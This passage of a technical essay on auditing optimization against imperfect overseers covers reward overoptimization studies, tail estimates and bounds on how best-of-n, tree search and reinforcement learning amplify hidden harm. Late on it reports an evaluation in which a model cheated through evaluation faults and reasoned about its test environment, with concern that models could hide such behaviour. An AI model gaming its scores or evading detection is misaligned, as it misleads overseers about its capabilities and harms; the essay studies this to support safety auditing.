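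They also tested the tail of the score, not of the error. They consider a light-tailed score a strong sign of a light-tailed error, since a heavy-tailed error could produce one only if a second heavy tail cancelled it out. But large errors can also occur within a normal-looking distribution of scores if the overseer gives ordinary high scores to terrible plans, as happens when the harm is hidden.

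Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, applied the Hill estimator to 1,024 answers for each of 500 prompts and reported tails that range from light to heavy. This is compatible with the finding of light tails, because they first rescale scores to run from 0 to 1 and call a tail heavy if many answers score near the maximum. A bounded score cannot be heavy-tailed in the sense that Kwa and colleagues use. The variation between prompts still matters, because pooling all tasks into one plot could hide the few on which the overseer behaves differently.

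The shape of the score distribution reveals little by itself, so inspecting it can't replace re-examining some of the top plans. When Gui and colleagues tried to predict where limiting the number of candidates would help, a measure of the spread among the highest scores did no better than chance, while their statistic based on which answers were correct did better.

These experiments mostly cover question answering, mathematics problems and programming tasks. An overseer that scores an agent by money earned or another real-world quantity could see much more extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues point out that financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed, so light tails in today's reward models are not evidence about such an overseer.

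### Running the check

An auditor can begin by scoring a large sample of unselected plans, separately for each kind of task, and plotting the logarithm of the share of plans above each score. A straight line indicates an exponential tail, a line that steepens indicates a lighter one, and a line that flattens out indicates a heavy one. Gui and colleagues recommend making this plot for answers known to be bad, because it then shows how far errors can raise a bad plan's score. The Hill estimate can supplement the plot if the auditor tries several values of k and trusts the estimate only where it stays steady. An optimizer that searches for high-scoring plans can probe further into the tail than sampling does.

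The auditor then re-examines the highest-scoring plans with a second source of truth. If their true value stops rising with the score, the cause could be either a heavy tail or dependence, and the plots for known-bad plans can help tell the two apart. Planted harmful plans show whether harm goes with unusually high or unusually variable scores.

All these methods need enough plans in the range the search selects from. For best-of-1,000, half the winners come from the top 0.07% of plans. A sample of 30,000 contains about 21 plans from that range, and a sample of 1,000 probably contains none or one. The Hill estimate has a relative standard error of roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of tail values used, so 100 values give an error of about 10%. Hsu and colleagues set k to the square root of the sample size, so they use 32 of their 1,024 answers and get an error of about 18%. They warn that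 the estimate can be very noisy with fewer than 50 samples.

Rare scoring failures set a stricter limit. Suppose a few plans get enormous, undeserved scores, but the auditor sees none in 30,000 plans. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as one in 10,000, and at that rate a search with 1,000 candidates would include such a plan 9.5% of the time. To bring this below 1%, the auditor needs about 300,000 plans without such a failure, or 300 times the number of candidates in the search. This is often feasible, since it requires only scores.

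No sample can rule out a problem in larger searches. Gui and colleagues prove that for any results from searches of up to a given number of candidates, some overseer would produce practically the same results and still fail in a larger search. Adding a heavy-tailed error to a tiny fraction of plans is enough to create such an overseer. The rarer the error, the larger the search needed to expose it, so an auditor who has tested the tail for best-of-1,000 has to test it again before the developer moves to best-of-60,000.

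## Calibrating against measured overoptimization

The amplification factors so far rest on assumptions about how scores and harm are distributed, so an auditor will want to check them against measurements. Several groups have run a search to maximize an imperfect score (the proxy reward) while tracking a better score (the gold reward) that stands for true value. The gold reward usually rises at first, then levels off or falls. Overoptimization occurs when further increases in the proxy reward lower the gold reward. These experiments measure average quality, but the estimate needs the frequency of a rare and severe harm, so using them for calibration requires an argument connecting the two.

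### A gold model in place of people

Collecting enough human judgements to trace such a curve would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. It came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They set aside a tenth of the pairs and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy both by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher.

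They describe the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. Two short formulas fitted the averages well:

best-of-n: gold gain = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d(α − β ln d)

The gain is measured in standard deviations of the gold score, relative to the original model's average. The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. A larger α makes the initial rise steeper, and a larger β makes overoptimization set in sooner. If gold scores have normal tails, K nats of optimization can raise the gold score by at most √(2K) standard deviations, so α for best-of-n cannot exceed 1.41, which is roughly what a perfect proxy would achieve.

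The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This is at d = α/(2β), or a KL divergence of α²/(4β²), where the gain is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the peak's position.) The gain returns to zero at twice the peak's d, or four times its KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. The gain returns to zero at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

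For a worked example, let α be 1 and β be 0.25 for best-of-n. These are round numbers for illustration, not fitted values.

| Candidates (n) | KL in nats | d | Gold gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

Best-of-n peaks at 147 candidates, but the peak is so flat that best-of-1,000 loses only a twentieth of the gain. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.24, reinforcement learning peaks at d = 4.48, or 20 nats, with a gain of 1.08. At 4 nats, where best-of-n peaks, reinforcement learning gains only 0.87. I chose these values to reproduce the pattern Gao and colleagues observed, in which reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize, and reached a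 somewhat higher peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had only seen data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the search with up to 60,000 candidates, or about 10 nats, and the gold scores still followed the formula. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable because it has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails for very small changes. Several alternatives that avoid this problem fitted or extrapolated worse. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score.

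These results are averages over many questions. For a single question, the gold score can move erratically as the number of candidates grows. The paper gives an example using a proxy with 12 million parameters and the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, the search picks "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it picks an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scores much higher than the sponge answer but the gold model scores at −0.34. With 30,000, it picks an answer about a pothole, and the gold score rises to 0.55.

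Gao and colleagues link α and β to different kinds of error. They attribute the shortfall in α to noise in the proxy. Since normal, independent noise cannot make the gold reward fall, they suspect that the decline comes mostly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This failure, which they associate with β, is more like a blind spot than noise is.

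### What moves the peak

Larger proxies did better under both methods, and the constants changed smoothly with proxy size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fit all sizes and only β varied. This regularity let Gao and colleagues predict the height of the peak for a given proxy size.

More training data also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the proxies substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times did not. Gao and colleagues found only weak evidence that proxies that predict held-out labels equally well also resist optimization equally well, regardless of their size and training data.

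The size of the model that writes the answers made little difference to overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter model started from a better average than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is mildly encouraging for the estimate because it suggests that a more capable base policy does not automatically exploit the overseer's errors more at the same search strength. But the comparison covers only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate the proxy. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for systems that can.

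"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that a penalty on KL divergence during reinforcement learning did not raise the gold reward at a given divergence. The penalty only stopped the model earlier on the same curve of gold reward against divergence. The paper notes that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Retraining the proxy on fresh answers may help more. If a developer splits the same total d into k equal rounds and trains a new proxy before each one, the final gold reward rises by β·d·ln k, assuming α and β stay the same and the distances add up. In the reinforcement-learning example, reaching d = 4.48 in four rounds would add 1.49 to a gain of 1.08. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and the formula must fail at some point because it predicts unlimited gains as k grows. New labels from the same gold model would also share that model's blind spots.

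### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, compared with the original model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that overoptimization still occurs without a separate reward model to exploit.

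They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven settings for how far the model could move from its starting point. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those in the data set, and they used the win rate in place of the gold reward. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Many runs did best after only a quarter of the training data.

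Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula and a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, both fitted these win rates with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. So the hump seems robust, but we can't tell from these data which formula to use to extrapolate beyond it.

The smallest model overoptimized almost at once, and the largest was less prone to it. This appears to conflict with the finding that larger policies do not change the position of the peak. The likely explanation is that in direct training one model is both the policy and the reward model. Comparing the trained model's probabilities with the original's gives an implicit reward for every answer, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models are more robust.

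Rafailov and colleagues also show that preference data leave much of the model's behaviour undetermined. In their simplest example, which has three possible answers, the first is preferred to the second in one comparison, the second is preferred to the first in another, and the third is never compared. A model that splits its answers evenly between the first two fits these data, but one that always gives the third fits them equally well. In small simulations, all three methods shifted probability towards sequences that the data never covered. Training can therefore raise the base rate of a plan with hidden harm, even if nobody has ever judged that plan. The implied reward's accuracy on labelled pairs would give little warning of this, since within each model size it had no visible relation to the win rate.

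### How much selection the data can support

A developer can't tell from any of this how many comparisons are enough for a given search. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*.

Their theory starts from a large set of possible responses, each with an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. The data set contains M comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come. A policy then uses the data to pick a relevant response, while its KL divergence from a base policy that ignores rewards is at most K nats. They prove that its average gain in gold reward is at most

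σ × √(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The part with K is the familiar limit on how far a given divergence can shift an average. The part with M comes from counting the responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so picking one of those yields an average reward. At best, the policy picks the highest of about 2pM normal draws, and the expected maximum is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). (The 1 covers the option of falling back on an average response.) The argument doesn't depend on a reward model, so the limit applies however the comparisons are used.

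Let M be 300,000 and p be 0.01. Then 2pM is 6,000 and ln 6,001 is 8.70, so a divergence above 8.70 nats cannot raise the bound on average gold reward. At that divergence, the bound is √17.4, or 4.17, standard deviations. Since K nats correspond to about e^(K+1) candidates, the limit is 2.718 × 6,001, or about 16,300 candidates. The running example, with 1,000 candidates and 5.91 nats, is well below this limit. For 1,000 candidates to reach it, the data set would have to shrink to about 18,000 comparisons.

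This is only an upper limit, and Aouad and colleagues can guarantee much less. They construct a data set that compares every pair among √(2M) responses and prove that the gain can then keep growing with K, up to a constant factor, until K reaches ln(p√(2M)). The table gives both thresholds for 300,000 comparisons.

| Share of responses relevant to a prompt (p) | KL beyond which the bound stops rising | Candidates | KL up to which growth is guaranteed | Candidates |
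|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.4 nats | 1,600 | none | none |
| 0.01 | 8.7 nats | 16,300 | 2.0 nats | 20 |
| 0.1 | 11.0 nats | 163,000 | 4.3 nats | 210 |

For very large data sets, the two bounds differ only by a factor of √2 when measured in reward, which is why Aouad and colleagues call them tight. But hidden harm depends on the number of candidates, and the thresholds differ by a factor of about 800 when measured in candidates, in both rows where they can be compared. No one knows p for a real system, either. Aouad and colleagues call it "a stylized measure" of how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, and the upper limit on candidates is almost proportional to it. They advise letting K grow like ln(pM), which with these numbers would be 8.0 nats, or about 8,200 candidates, ignoring constant factors.

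Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, drawn from up to 1,000 prompts. For each of 128 new prompts, the search chose among up to 8,192 responses, and they recorded the highest average gold gain at any number of candidates. They then fitted a straight line in √(ln M) to the results from ten data-set sizes.

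With accurate labels, the line explained between 97.0% and 99.2% of the variance, depending on the size of the proxy and the optimization method. The two methods were best-of-n and a reweighting of the sampled responses that imitates an ideal form of reinforcement learning. When noise reversed about a third of the labels, the line explained 94.7% to 96.3%. In the main setting, a line in M explained only 57% of the variance, and a line in √M only 80%.

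The fit is good, but it tests only part of the theory. For the smallest proxy, a line in ln M explained 99.0% of the variation, against 99.2% for the square root, and with noisy labels it did slightly better than the square root. The two are hard to distinguish because √(ln M) only goes from 2.5 to 3.6 over the tested range, where it is nearly a linear function of ln M. The square root does fit better for the larger proxies with accurate labels. Each line also had a free slope and intercept, so the experiment tests the shape of the relationship but not the constants in the bound. Because the fits concern the height of the peak, the advice on where to set K still depends on the theory. The data are convincing evidence that returns diminish fast. By the bound, going from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons at p = 0.01 would raise the maximum gain by only 4%.

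The theory also explains a plateau in gold reward better than a decline. In the proofs, a response's proxy score is its expected gold reward given the data. Average gold and proxy rewards are then equal, so selecting harder can never lower the average gold reward. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must come from trained proxies whose scores differ from this expected reward.

### When best-of-n is close to the best possible

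Theorists disagree about how badly best-of-n suffers from a flawed reward model, largely because they measure success differently. Huang and colleagues measure average true reward and show that best-of-n can do much worse than a more cautious method. In their example, each candidate has a probability of at least 3/n of being a certain type of response, so the n candidates include at least one of that type about 95% of the time. The shortfall in reward is then at least 0.95 × √(n/32) times the reward model's root-mean-square error, or 5.3 times with 1,000 candidates. A modest average error can thus cause a large loss if it is concentrated on a type of response that the search reliably finds.

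Sriraman and Block argue that win rate is often the more natural measure, since people usually compare answers instead of assigning them numbers. They describe the reward model's quality by ε, the share of random pairs that it ranks wrongly. Best-of-n then falls short of the win rate of any chosen ideal policy by at most a constant times

n·ε·ln(1/ε) + D

where D measures how much of the ideal policy's behaviour is too rare under the base policy for n samples to find. The first term grows with n and represents the exploitation of ranking errors. The second shrinks with n. With the best choice of n, no other method that only draws samples and scores them can do better in the worst case, apart from a logarithmic factor.

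The result helps explain why this simple method works well in practice, but it offers little reassurance about a search with 1,000 candidates. If the unstated constant is 1, keeping the first term below 0.1 at n = 1,000 requires a reward model that misranks only about one pair in 100,000. With a score that misranks 17% of pairs, as in one of the simulations by Gui and colleagues, the term exceeds 1 at four candidates, and the result then guarantees nothing. Actual performance can be much better than a worst-case guarantee, so one still has to find the best n by experiment.

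They also propose a variant whose guarantee does not get worse as n grows. It draws n candidates and picks one at random from the top n/M, where M is a fixed number. They do not discuss what this means for hidden harm, but it caps the amplification factor at M however many candidates the search draws, because no candidate wins with a probability above M/n. Picking at random from the top ten of 1,000 lowers the cap from 1,000 to 100. If scores are normally distributed, the average winning score falls from 3.24 standard deviations above the mean to about 2.65.

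Sriraman and Block explain why the two theories' conclusions differ. The unfavourable cases for average reward depend on a small set of outputs that are very unlikely under the base policy but differ greatly in reward, and such outputs hardly affect the win rate. A plan with a severe hidden harm is an output of this kind. If one selected plan in 1,000 is a disaster, the win rate can change by at most 0.1 percentage points. A proof that best-of-n is nearly optimal for win rate therefore doesn't establish how likely hidden harm is.

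### From average quality to rare harm

The gold reward in these experiments is itself a proxy, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. People who label answers may choose one that only appears to do what they want. As an example, Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Their curves show how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people intend, so they don't measure harms that neither model detects.

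Two cases can have identical gold curves but very different rates of harm if the gold reward ignores that harm. In both cases here, one plan in a million makes the SmartVault's guards ill, and neither the proxy nor the gold reward accounts for the illness. In the scattered case, the harmful plans are a random sample of all plans. In the concentrated case, they are the millionth of plans with the highest proxy scores. Each plan's proxy and gold scores are the same in both cases, so the search picks the same plans and the gold curves are identical for every n. Yet best-of-1,000 selects a harmful plan once in a million searches in the scattered case and about once in 1,000 in the concentrated case. Among 10,000 selected plans, the expected number of hidden harms is 0.01 in the scattered case and 10 in the concentrated case.

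Intermediate values fit the curve equally well. If a twentieth of the harmful plans are at the very top and the rest are scattered, the amplification factor is about 51. Any factor up to the ceiling is compatible with any gold curve, as long as the gold model has the proxy's blind spot.

Average gold reward is a poor way to detect harmful plans, even if the gold model recognises the harm. Suppose a harmful plan scores ten standard deviations below an ordinary one on the gold scale. In the concentrated case, this lowers the average gold reward by only 0.01. If gold scores among the selected plans have a standard deviation of about 1, distinguishing that drop from zero at two standard errors would take about 40,000 selected plans. About 40 of those would be harmful, and someone checking the gold scores individually would probably find one within the first 3,000.

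A visible drop is just as hard to interpret. In the worked example, the gold reward falls by about 0.05 between the peak and n = 1,000. This could mean that every selected answer is slightly worse, that one answer in 200 is worse by ten standard deviations, or that improvements elsewhere partly offset a larger number of bad failures.

Theoretical work on catastrophe often relies on averages too. In the selection model of Marklund and colleagues, which resembles that of Aouad and colleagues, performance is catastrophic if average true reward falls below a threshold. True reward lies between −1 and 1, so the worst possible outcome in one case out of 1,000 lowers the average by at most 0.002. That would not count as catastrophic unless the average was already close to the threshold. Bagnell, Schneider and Zanette (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, make the corresponding point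 about rare successes, that two policies can have the same average reward but very different chances of an exceptionally good result. They therefore train on the probability of exceeding each reward level. An auditor of hidden harm has the same reason to look at the probability of very low true reward.

Some of the evidence does carry over. The experiments confirm that an ordinary search can exploit a reward model's errors strongly enough to lower average quality, and that this can happen within the range of best-of-n. They also give a developer a reason to stop adding candidates once the average gain peaks, because more candidates raise the ceiling on hidden harm without improving the average. In the worked example, going from 64 candidates to 1,000 lowers the average gain from 0.99 to 0.95 and raises the ceiling from 64 to 1,000 times the base rate.

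Improving the overseer also has a drawback, because a better proxy moves the peak to a larger n. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, doubling the number of comparisons roughly doubles the number of candidates that the data might support. A developer who follows the peak will then search harder, which will raise the ceiling for any remaining blind spot in proportion. The new data may well lower the base rate of hidden harm by exposing some blind spots, but the gold curve does not show whether this happened.

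The same experimental design could measure hidden harm if it recorded a different quantity. The evaluation by Aouad and colleagues used 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, or slightly more than a million in total. At the running example's base rate, only about one of those would be harmful. An auditor can avoid this shortage by planting harmful responses. The auditor trains the proxy on labels that ignore the planted harm, then finds the percentile u of each planted response's proxy score among the ordinary responses to the same prompt. The average of n·uⁿ⁻¹ over the planted responses estimates the amplification factor for every n, and the auditor can plot this estimate beside the gold curve. With 8,192 responses per prompt, the estimate should be usable at n = 1,000 but not at n = 60,000, because the pool is too small to show whether a response ranks in the top 1/60,000.

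## Adjusting for searches stronger than independent sampling

In best-of-1,000, the scores determine which candidate the system keeps but not which candidates it draws. The ceiling on hidden harm, n times the base rate, depends on the scores not affecting the draws. Stronger searches let the scores shape the proposals too. A tree search extends the partial plans that score well, reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the plans, and a capable proposer may have learned which plans the overseer scores highly before it writes anything. An auditor can sometimes still work out an equivalent n, the number of independent draws with the same ceiling, and use it in the same formulas. Otherwise, the auditor has to measure what the stronger search proposes or selects.

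### Building on partial plans

A system that writes a plan in steps can score the unfinished plan after each one. In the simplest version, it draws m possible continuations at every step, keeps the one that scores highest, and goes on from there. Over k steps it draws only m × k continuations, but for the ceiling on hidden harm

equivalent n = mᵏ

To see why, imagine sampling the whole tree in advance, with m branches at each of k steps. The tree contains mᵏ complete plans. Each plan, taken alone, follows the base policy's distribution, so its probability of carrying a hidden harm is the base rate. The search must end at one of these plans, so its chance of ending at a harmful one is at most mᵏ times the base rate. This bound holds however the search moves through the tree, even if it explores several branches in parallel or returns to an earlier one.

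A search that draws ten continuations at each of three steps draws 30 in total and has the same ceiling as best-of-1,000. With six steps, it draws 60 and has the same ceiling as best-of-1,000,000. If the base rate is one in a million, that ceiling rules nothing out.

How close the search comes to this ceiling depends on how the harm arises. Suppose a SmartVault plan has six steps and is harmful only if it makes one particular choice at every step. If the base policy makes each of these choices one time in ten, the base rate is one in a million. If the score favours the harmful choice each time, the search takes it whenever it is among the ten continuations, which happens 65% of the time. The search then makes all six harmful choices 7.6% of the time, an amplification factor of about 76,000, whereas best-of-60 on complete plans could not exceed a factor of 60.

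By contrast, suppose the harm comes from a single step: the gas is the only dangerous choice, and the base policy is equally unlikely to choose it whatever the rest of the plan looks like. Then only the selection at that step can favour the gas, by a factor of at most ten, however many steps the plan has.

An auditor can estimate where a given harm falls between these cases by planting it and measuring, at each step on the path to it, how often the harmful continuation beats m − 1 ordinary ones. Multiplying that chance by m gives a term for each step, and the product of these terms estimates the path's amplification factor. If the scores of unfinished plans carry no information, every term is 1 and the search is no stronger than a single draw. The staged method that Eshra and colleagues use to estimate rare events depends on the same multiplication, so a staged search can reach rare failures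 about as efficiently as an auditor can.

Some systems rewrite whole plans in response to their scores, or adjust a plan step by step in the direction that raises its score. These searches don't produce a tree of base-policy draws. They can reach plans that the base policy would practically never propose, so there may be no finite n that gives a valid ceiling. The auditor then has to run the search and re-examine the plans it selects.

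### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL

Reinforcement learning changes the base policy itself. The simplest conversion treats a policy with a KL divergence of K nats as equivalent to about e^(K+1) candidates, but this is unreliable.

Gao and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's need for more KL than best-of-n to how the two methods search. Best-of-n searches close to the original policy, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy left by the previous one. Without a KL penalty, the divergence from the original policy grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, as one would expect if each update moves the policy about the same distance in the same direction, because KL behaves like a squared distance. Doubling the number of updates then quadruples the KL. Quadrupling the KL of best-of-n from 3 nats to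 12 takes an increase from about 54 candidates to about 440,000.

Part of the movement also has nothing to do with the reward. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that raise its KL but leave both the proxy and the gold reward unchanged. Suppose scores and writing style both follow bell curves. A policy that shifts its scores up by 3.24 standard deviations, the average gain of best-of-1,000, raises its KL by half the square of that, or 5.25 nats. If its writing style drifts equally far in a direction that doesn't affect the score, the total is 10.5 nats. The conversion would equate this policy with about 100,000 candidates, although its scores are no higher than those of best-of-1,000.

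KL can also understate optimization, because a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially with little KL divergence. A policy that concentrates on rare harmful plans is the extreme case. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL works for measuring optimization within one method but not for comparing methods.

OpenAI adds that best-of-n has the advantage over reinforcement learning only per nat of KL divergence. Its KL grows so slowly with n that reinforcement learning needs much less computation to reach large divergences. The post's figure of around 10 nats for reinforcement learning dates from 2022, and OpenAI hoped to go much further with better reward models and training, so the figure can't be used to estimate how far a model trained in 2025 or 2026 has moved. A developer can use a sample of a particular model's outputs to estimate its divergence.

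### Matching the score instead

Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score as another measure of optimization, because both methods directly maximize it. The two methods' gold reward curves looked much more alike when plotted against proxy score than against KL. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to match best-of-n's gold reward, but later reached a higher peak. A KL penalty made the relationship between the two scores worse because, at a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold reward.

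We can define the equivalent n as the number of independent draws whose winner would have the same average score as the search's output. A trained policy whose average score is 3.24 standard deviations above the original average would then count as best-of-1,000. This rule is reasonable for comparing average quality, but it can understate hidden harm.

The reason is the spread of the scores. In its idealized form, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies each plan's probability by an exponential function of its score. If the scores are normally distributed, this shifts the whole distribution upwards without narrowing it, whereas the scores of best-of-1,000 winners are close together. About 3.9% of the trained policy's plans score more than five standard deviations above the original average, compared with 0.03% of best-of-1,000 winners. If score and harmfulness are jointly normal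 and the base rate is one in a million, the amplification factors are as follows.

| Correlation between score and harmfulness | Best-of-1,000 | Idealized reinforcement learning, same average score |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.0012 | 0.0051 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| 0.3 | 41 | 78 |
| 0.5 | 207 | 870 |

The trained policy has a lower KL than best-of-1,000 (5.25 nats against 5.91) but amplifies harm more at every positive correlation. At a correlation of 0.6, it would amplify harm by a factor of about 2,500, which best-of-1,000 cannot reach. So neither KL nor the average score gives an equivalent n that is safe to use for rare harms.

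It is better to treat the trained model as a new base policy and measure its base rate of harm directly. The ordinary ceiling then applies to any further search. If training makes a one-in-a-million harm 50 times as common, best-of-1,000 on top of the trained model has a ceiling of 5%, compared with 0.1% for the original model.

A developer who already has a base rate for the original model can sometimes avoid the new measurement. A language model assigns a probability to every text, so one can sample outputs from the trained model and compute how much more likely each has become. For any number M,

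chance of hidden harm ≤ M × original base rate + share of outputs that became more than M times as likely

This holds because harmful outputs that became at most M times as likely contribute no more than the first term, and the second term covers every output that became more than M times as likely, harmful or not. If 0.2% of outputs became more than 1,000 times as likely, the ceiling in the running example is 0.1% + 0.2% = 0.3%.

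After heavy training the bound becomes useless. At 10 nats, a typical output has become about 22,000 times as likely. M then has to be perhaps 100,000 before the second term is small, which makes the first term alone 10%. Much of the increase in likelihood may reflect the wording of the plans rather than their content, but the calculation can't separate the two.

### A proposer that knows more than the predictor

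A capable proposer may search before it submits a plan. Suppose it can predict the overseer's scores exactly and submits the best of 1,000 plans it considered. Choosing the best of 1,000 such submissions then selects from a million plans, so the equivalent n is the product of the two numbers. But an auditor usually cannot count the plans a model considered, and a model that has learned what scores well does not have to consider alternatives at all. The auditor can avoid the count by measuring the base rate on the submitted plans, as long as the proposer behaves the same way during the audit as it does in use.

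The estimate needs a separate term for a proposer that uses knowledge the predictor lacks to construct a harmful plan that looks good. Let s be the share of tasks in which this happens, and q the chance that the search then selects the plan. Hence:

chance of hidden harm = s × q + (1 − s) × base rate × amplification factor

where the base rate and the factor refer to the remaining tasks. In the running example with a correlation of 0.3, the second term is about 41 in a million. If the constructed plans always win, the first term overtakes it as soon as s exceeds one task in 24,000. No equivalent n can represent this term, because s depends on what the proposer is trying to achieve and on what it knows.

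Much therefore depends on whether the proposer can have information that the predictor lacks. If neither has information about a harm, the proposer cannot aim for it, and only chance and selection can bring it about. For this reason, some alignment researchers imagine the planner, the predictor and the reporter as small components on top of one large shared network, so that the reporter can draw on whatever the planner uses. Another option is to give the overseer the reasoning or internal activations that produced a plan, along with the plan itself. An honest reporter could then reveal a harm that the planner predicted, as long as the overseer asked about it.

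Shared knowledge would reduce s but not remove the statistical effect. Training could teach the SmartVault's planner that plans with a certain gas score well, even though no part of the system represents the illness the gas later causes in the guards. The planner would then propose the gas more often.

A capable model can gain a lot from strategies that a score was not meant to reward. In June 2026, METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It defines cheating as improving one's result through faults in the evaluation or through strategies that the task rules out.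 The time horizon estimate depends heavily on how one counts cheating attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. It also thinks the prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats. Even so, the highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from how METR treats successes the model achieved in unintended ways. An overseer that relied on the uncorrected results would have greatly overrated the model.

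The cheating is a reason not to assume that plans which exploit a score are rare among a capable model's proposals. It is not hidden harm as the estimate defines it, because METR detected it and breaking the rules of a test does no serious damage. Any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as a success in the strict figure of 11.3 hours.

METR is somewhat reassured that the bad behaviour was so overt, because its detection suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed more dangerous tendencies. METR might worry more if future models showed much less of it, since those models could have learned to evade detection. It observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and it argues that an ordinary evaluation before release cannot settle whether a model is merely hiding its behaviour. The s measured in an audit could therefore be much lower than the s in use. (OpenAI had to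 approve METR's post before publication, although METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.)

### The limit of full maximization

All of these searches leave most possible plans unexamined. Marklund and colleagues analyse the opposite limit, an agent that knows its environment and carries out whichever policy maximizes its proxy reward. They ask how much information about people's true preferences the proxy must contain for the average true reward to reach a safety threshold V, on their scale from −1 to 1. Their theorem states that

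information ≥ (1/a) × [V log(V/b) + (1 − V) log((1 − V)/(1 − b))]

The baseline b is the average true reward, plus half the standard deviation, when the agent maximizes an objective unrelated to what people want. The attainability a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the single easiest outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability V and one with probability b.

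The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The true rewards of different outcomes must be independent draws from one distribution, so the agent can't learn anything about one outcome from the reward of another. The set of attainable outcomes must not depend on how good the outcomes are. The designer must fix the proxy in advance, without knowing the environment where the agent will use it.

Marklund and colleagues work through a simplified case that shows where the formula comes from. Suppose one in 1,000 outcomes is safe and the rest are unsafe. The outcomes are divided at random into a million groups. Only one group will be attainable in the environment, and nobody knows which one when the designer writes the objective. The agent will bring about the top-scoring outcome in that group. For this outcome to be safe half the time, the top-scoring outcome must be safe in half of the million groups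 on average. Raising the chance from 0.1% to 50% takes about four bits of information per group, and these amounts add up because the groups are independent. Concentrating the information on a few groups does not lower the total.

These numbers correspond to V = 0.5, b = 0.001 and a = one in a million. The bracket is

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999) = 3.98 bits

and dividing by a gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Since the answer to one comparison between two outcomes carries at most one bit, a designer would need at least 4 million comparisons. That is about 13 times as many as the largest data set in the experiments of Aouad and colleagues, but hardly impossible. The theorem gives only a lower limit, so half a megabyte might still not be enough.

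Marklund and colleagues consider much larger amounts. In their example of a coding agent, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a plan for all contingencies might have to list millions or billions of outcomes, for a total of millions or billions of terabytes. The formula gives such figures only for extreme values of a or b.

| Baseline (b) | Attainability (a) | Information needed for V = 0.5 |
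|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | one in a million | 0.5 megabytes |
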